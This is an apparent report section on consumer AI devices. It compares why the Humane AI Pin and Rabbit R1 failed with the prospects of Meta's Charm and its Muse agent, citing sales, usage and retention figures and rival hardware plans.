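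Humane's AI Pin got terrible reviews. Marques Brownlee, a popular YouTube reviewer, called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed". He complained that it was slow and unreliable, had terrible battery life, and did nothing better than a smartphone (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*). David Pierce of The Verge used one for two weeks and couldn't think of anyone who should buy it. Owners reported wrong answers and tasks that the Pin never finished. Humane also warned them to stop using the charging case after finding that it might catch fire.

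Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 AI Pins in the first year. Internal documents that The Verge published in August 2024 showed about 10,000 sold and 3,000 returned, according to Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins*. More than 1,000 people cancelled their orders after the reviews appeared. From May to August, customers returned more Pins than they bought.

A Humane spokesperson said the reporting contained "inaccuracies" but didn't name any. The numbers are probably rough. MacRumors' *Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales* (2024) puts the returns at $1 million, whereas 3,000 Pins at full price would be worth about $2.1 million. But even if Humane had sold twice as many Pins as the documents showed, it would have missed its target by 80%.

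In October 2024 Humane cut the Pin's price to $499 for a version without the original accessories. Four months later, HP (2025) announced that it would pay $116 million for Humane's software, engineers, and more than 300 patents and patent applications. The price was about half of what investors had put into the company. HP did not take over the Pin.

The Pins stopped working on 28 February 2025, ten days after HP's announcement, when they lost their connection to Humane's servers. Humane told owners to download their photos and notes before it deleted their data, and offered refunds only to people still within the 90-day return period. Someone who had bought a Pin at launch had spent over $900 on it.

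The Pin failed mainly because its AI and hardware didn't work well enough. At $699, either fault alone would have been hard to forgive. The discount didn't save the product, but by then most potential buyers had probably seen the reviews. The Pin's failure is weaker evidence about whether people want a separate device at all, because hardly anyone had the chance to try a good one.

### The Rabbit R1

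The R1 is a closer match for the Charm. Rabbit showed it in January 2024 at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas. It was a small orange box with a touchscreen, a camera and a push-to-talk button. It cost $199 with no subscription, but owners had to supply their own SIM card for mobile data. Rabbit promised an agent that would use services such as Uber and DoorDash for the owner, which is roughly what Muse does now.

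The R1's agent often didn't work. Devindra Hardawar of Engadget called the device "a $199 AI toy that fails at almost everything". The touchscreen didn't respond to ordinary taps and swipes, so even opening the settings was a chore. Lance Ulanoff, who liked the Charm very much this December, reviewed the R1 in May 2024 and found it slow and poorly thought out, according to TechRadar's *rabbit returns* (2025). His praise for the Charm therefore counts for a little more, because he doesn't like every AI gadget he reviews.

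The R1 still sold well at first. In its update for the first quarter of 2024, rabbit (2024) reported more than 100,000 sales while the first owners were only just receiving their devices. Most buyers must have ordered before they could try an R1 or read a full review, so the sales show that many people liked the idea of a $199 device for an AI agent, but not whether they liked using it.

Jesse Lyu, Rabbit's chief executive, was still giving total R1 sales as "more than 100,000" in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage* (2026). He would have had good reason to mention 200,000 if Rabbit had reached it, so sales probably slowed sharply once people knew what the R1 was like.

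The best evidence on use is Lyu's statement to Fast Company in September 2024, reported by 9to5Google, that owners used only about 5,000 R1s daily, or roughly 5% of those sold. Some of the other owners may have used theirs every week. Lyu also says that customers returned fewer than 5% of R1s, which TechRadar takes as a sign that they were happy. But if both figures are right, about nine in ten R1s were neither returned nor in daily use, and many owners may have kept a $199 device they had stopped using.

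The figure for daily use is two years old, and Rabbit has since improved the software a lot. An update in 2025 fixed the touchscreen and let owners create small apps by describing them. Engadget's *Rabbit plots its redemption arc* describes making a working guitar tuner in about five minutes. Rabbit doesn't appear to have published a later figure, so it's unclear whether the better software brought people back.

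Lyu, who sells a second device himself, told Engadget that the biggest barrier was that "no one wants to carry around two devices". He said this after his company had fixed many of the early faults.

Rabbit has since stopped making the R1, TechSpot reported on 23 September 2026, the day Zuckerberg showed the Charm. Rabbit is selling its remaining stock and has no plans for an R2. Its new software, OS3, works in a browser, Telegram and iMessage, so people can use it on devices they already own. It also runs on the R1, whose owners have fared much better than Humane's customers. Rabbit still expects to release new hardware within months, a "Cyberdeck" for people who write software by describing it to an AI.

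Lyu calls the R1 a business success, with a gross margin of 45% to 50%. On 100,000 sales at $199, that would leave about $9 million to $10 million for everything except making the devices. Rabbit has raised about $60 million and has 15 employees, some of whom went on strike after saying they hadn't been paid for months. Lyu says the company has since raised more money and is stable.

Price probably doesn't explain the R1's failure, since so many people paid it. Unreliable AI did the most damage at launch, and the awkward controls added to it. Having to carry a second device probably explains much of what happened later, though it's hard to be sure because Rabbit was also short of money and had a bad reputation by then.

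### Which problems the Charm solves

The table compares the likely causes of both failures with the Charm's position in December 2026.

| Possible cause | Ai Pin | R1 | Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI | A main cause | The main cause at launch | Much less of a problem |
| Hardware faults | A main cause | A smaller cause | Fewer known faults, but audio can stutter |
| Price | Made things worse | Unlikely | Lower than the Pin's, with a year of data |
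| A second device to carry | Hardly tested | Probably a main cause later | Still a problem |

The biggest change is in the AI. ABC News reports that Muse users have posted about having the agent cancel forgotten subscriptions, negotiate a cheaper internet bill and sort out unpaid parking tickets. People tend to post about successes, so these stories don't show how often Muse fails. But reviewers of the Pin and R1 struggled with much simpler jobs, and Gurman's week of errands with a Charm went far better.

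However, a better agent helps the Charm less than it would have helped the R1. In 2025 Lyu boasted that an R1 could order more Diet Coke from Amazon and that Siri and ChatGPT couldn't. By his account, owners had a reason to carry the device because nothing on their phones did the same job. Even so, Engadget says Rabbit has faced the question "Why can't this just be an app?" from the start. Meta has already released Muse as a free phone app, and the users in ABC's examples had their successes before anyone could buy a Charm.

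The Charm also avoids the Pin's worst hardware decisions. It has a screen, so owners don't have to read text projected onto their hands, and Meta promises up to 24 hours of battery life. Nobody has reported a safety problem, although faults in batteries and cases can take more than a few days to appear.

The included data makes the Charm considerably cheaper to own. A Pin owner paid $288 in monthly fees in the first year, while a Charm owner pays none. Over two years, the Pin would have cost $1,275, against about $419 for a Charm if data costs $10 a month in the second year. The R1 is a less encouraging comparison. It was $100 cheaper than the Charm, but most owners still didn't use it daily, which suggests that a low price can persuade people to try a gadget but isn't enough to make them carry it every day.

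Meta is also far less likely than Humane to run out of money, but it does abandon products. Siegler recalls that Portal, Meta's video-calling screen, "faded away" after seeming well timed for the pandemic. The Charm depends on Meta's servers as much as the Pin depended on Humane's. If Meta gave up on the Charm, owners would lose the use of a $299 device, but they could presumably continue with the same agent in the phone app without losing everything it had remembered for them.

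### How many people use Muse

Muse itself has been popular. *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026), Ammon News' reprint of a TechCrunch story, gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks apps. Muse had 10.9 million downloads in its first 40 days, including 10.2 million in the US. Only 11 other apps had reached 10 million US downloads that quickly. Most were games, and the most recent was Threads, Meta's social network, in July 2023.

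Usage figures are more informative than downloads, which include people who were only curious. Around the start of October, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. More than 4 million used it in some way. The larger group presumably includes people who open Muse to check on a task or read a suggestion without asking for anything new.

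Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 2.5 million daily users by 16 October, 15% more than a week earlier. In the US, 30% of new users were still using the app after seven days and 23% after 14, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for rivals including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The higher retention is a good sign for Meta, although an agent that sends updates and requests for approval gives users more reasons to come back than a chatbot that waits for a question.

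Meta has also spent heavily to attract these users. Sensor Tower estimates that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October, up from 23% in September. Meta can also promote Muse for free in apps that 3.6 billion people use every day, so it's hard to know how many people would have sought it out on their own.

Investors liked the agent too. Meta's shares rose nearly 25% between Muse's launch and 24 September, according to ABC News. Muse also set off a fall in other companies' shares. Fried attributes that fall to fears that customers will become less attached to brands when an agent does their shopping. The Charm can't explain much of this, because Zuckerberg didn't show it until 23 September. Other news may also have moved Meta's shares during those two weeks.

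On 21 October Zuckerberg predicted that Muse would earn more revenue per user than Meta's other apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Most Muse users were paying nothing at the time. If he is right, Meta could afford to sell the Charm at little or no profit to get people using Muse more.

### From a free app to a $299 device

Someone can download Muse in a minute, try it on one errand and delete it, but a Charm costs $299 and the buyer has to set it up, charge it and remember to carry it. Even though Muse is free, about three-quarters of new US users were no longer using it after two weeks, according to Sensor Tower.

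People who keep using the Muse app are the Charm's most likely customers, but the app already satisfies them. Someone who asks Muse for help ten times a day might love having a button for it, or might find the app easy enough to open. The number of Muse users roughly limits how many Charms Meta can sell for now, but it doesn't show what share of those users want one.

Meta could match or beat the earlier gadgets by selling to a small share of its agent's daily users. If 1% of the 2.5 million bought a Charm, Meta would sell 25,000, more than twice as many as Humane sold of the Pin. At 4%, it would sell 100,000, roughly matching the R1. Meta could therefore easily outsell the Pin without showing that the wider public wants such a device. At $299 each, 100,000 Charms would bring in about $30 million, or about 0.02% of Meta's 2024 revenue. To boost its hardware business, Meta would need to sell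 many more, or find that owners use Muse much more than before.

Meta does not appear to have published any sales figures for the Charm by 5 December, two days after it reached shops, and no waiting times or analysts' estimates are known. The first sales figures will be hard to interpret. If the Charm sells out, that could be because of strong demand or a small batch, and nobody could tell which without knowing how many Meta made. Early buyers will also be unusually keen on Muse, since the first online customers had to order through it.

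The R1's history suggests that early orders and a low return rate are weak evidence that owners will keep using a device. A better measure would be the share of Charms still in daily use after three months, ideally alongside data on how much their owners used Muse before. Another would be the share of owners who pay for mobile data once their free year ends.

### Devices from OpenAI, Apple and Amazon

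Meta is the first large technology company to unveil a device of this kind, according to Fried, but others are working on small AI devices. The products they sell now are very different from the ones they have announced or the press expects.

| Company | On sale | Announced | Press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Codex Micro, a $230 keypad | A family of ChatGPT devices, without dates | A speaker that moves around the home |
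| Apple | iPhone and Apple Watch | No small AI device known | A small AI device in development |
| Amazon | Echo speakers with the Alexa assistant | No pocket AI device known | A phone, which Amazon denies |

OpenAI's keypad, which a programmer would use at a desk, has little in common with the Charm. *OpenAI Just Launched Its First Hardware Product* (Gil, 2026) reports that the keypad has programmable buttons and a joystick for controlling Codex, the company's coding agent, and that OpenAI developed it with the keyboard maker Work Louder. Still, it shows that OpenAI also sees a use for physical buttons that control an agent, at least for people who work with one all day.

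In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying the hardware start-up of Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, for $6.5 billion. TechRadar reported that year that the first device would be a wearable without a screen, due in 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that a family of ChatGPT devices was coming but gave no release dates or specifications (Agarwal, 2026, *OpenAI president confirms a family of ChatGPT devices is coming soon*). None of these devices appears to have gone on sale by early December.

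A lawsuit from Apple may have changed the order of OpenAI's plans. Saleem (2026), in *OpenAI Bets On An AI Speaker That Physically Moves Around Your House*, says the company responded by prioritizing a screen-free speaker. The dispute continues, and OpenAI had countersued by 30 November, according to the title of a post on Tsai's blog. A speaker that stays at home would compete with the Charm only for owners who use theirs around the house.

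Much less is known about Apple's plans. Fried names Apple among the companies developing small AI devices but gives no details. For now, Apple competes with the Charm mainly through the iPhone and Apple Watch, which many potential buyers already own.

Amazon's Echo speakers let people talk to an AI assistant without a phone, but most of them need a wall socket. In July 2025 Amazon agreed to buy Bee, a start-up whose $50 wristband recorded and summarised its wearer's conversations. The wristband is closer to the Charm in size, though Bee built it mainly to take notes. Siegler writes that Amazon and OpenAI have both denied that they are building phones. He thinks that they, like Meta, want to make the iPhone less important without copying it.

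All this activity shows that large companies expect people to want AI devices, but sales are stronger evidence of demand. Humane's investors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put in $230 million, or about $23,000 for every Pin it sold. But a pocket device for ChatGPT could reach far more people who already use its AI than Humane's or Meta's device, because ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025.
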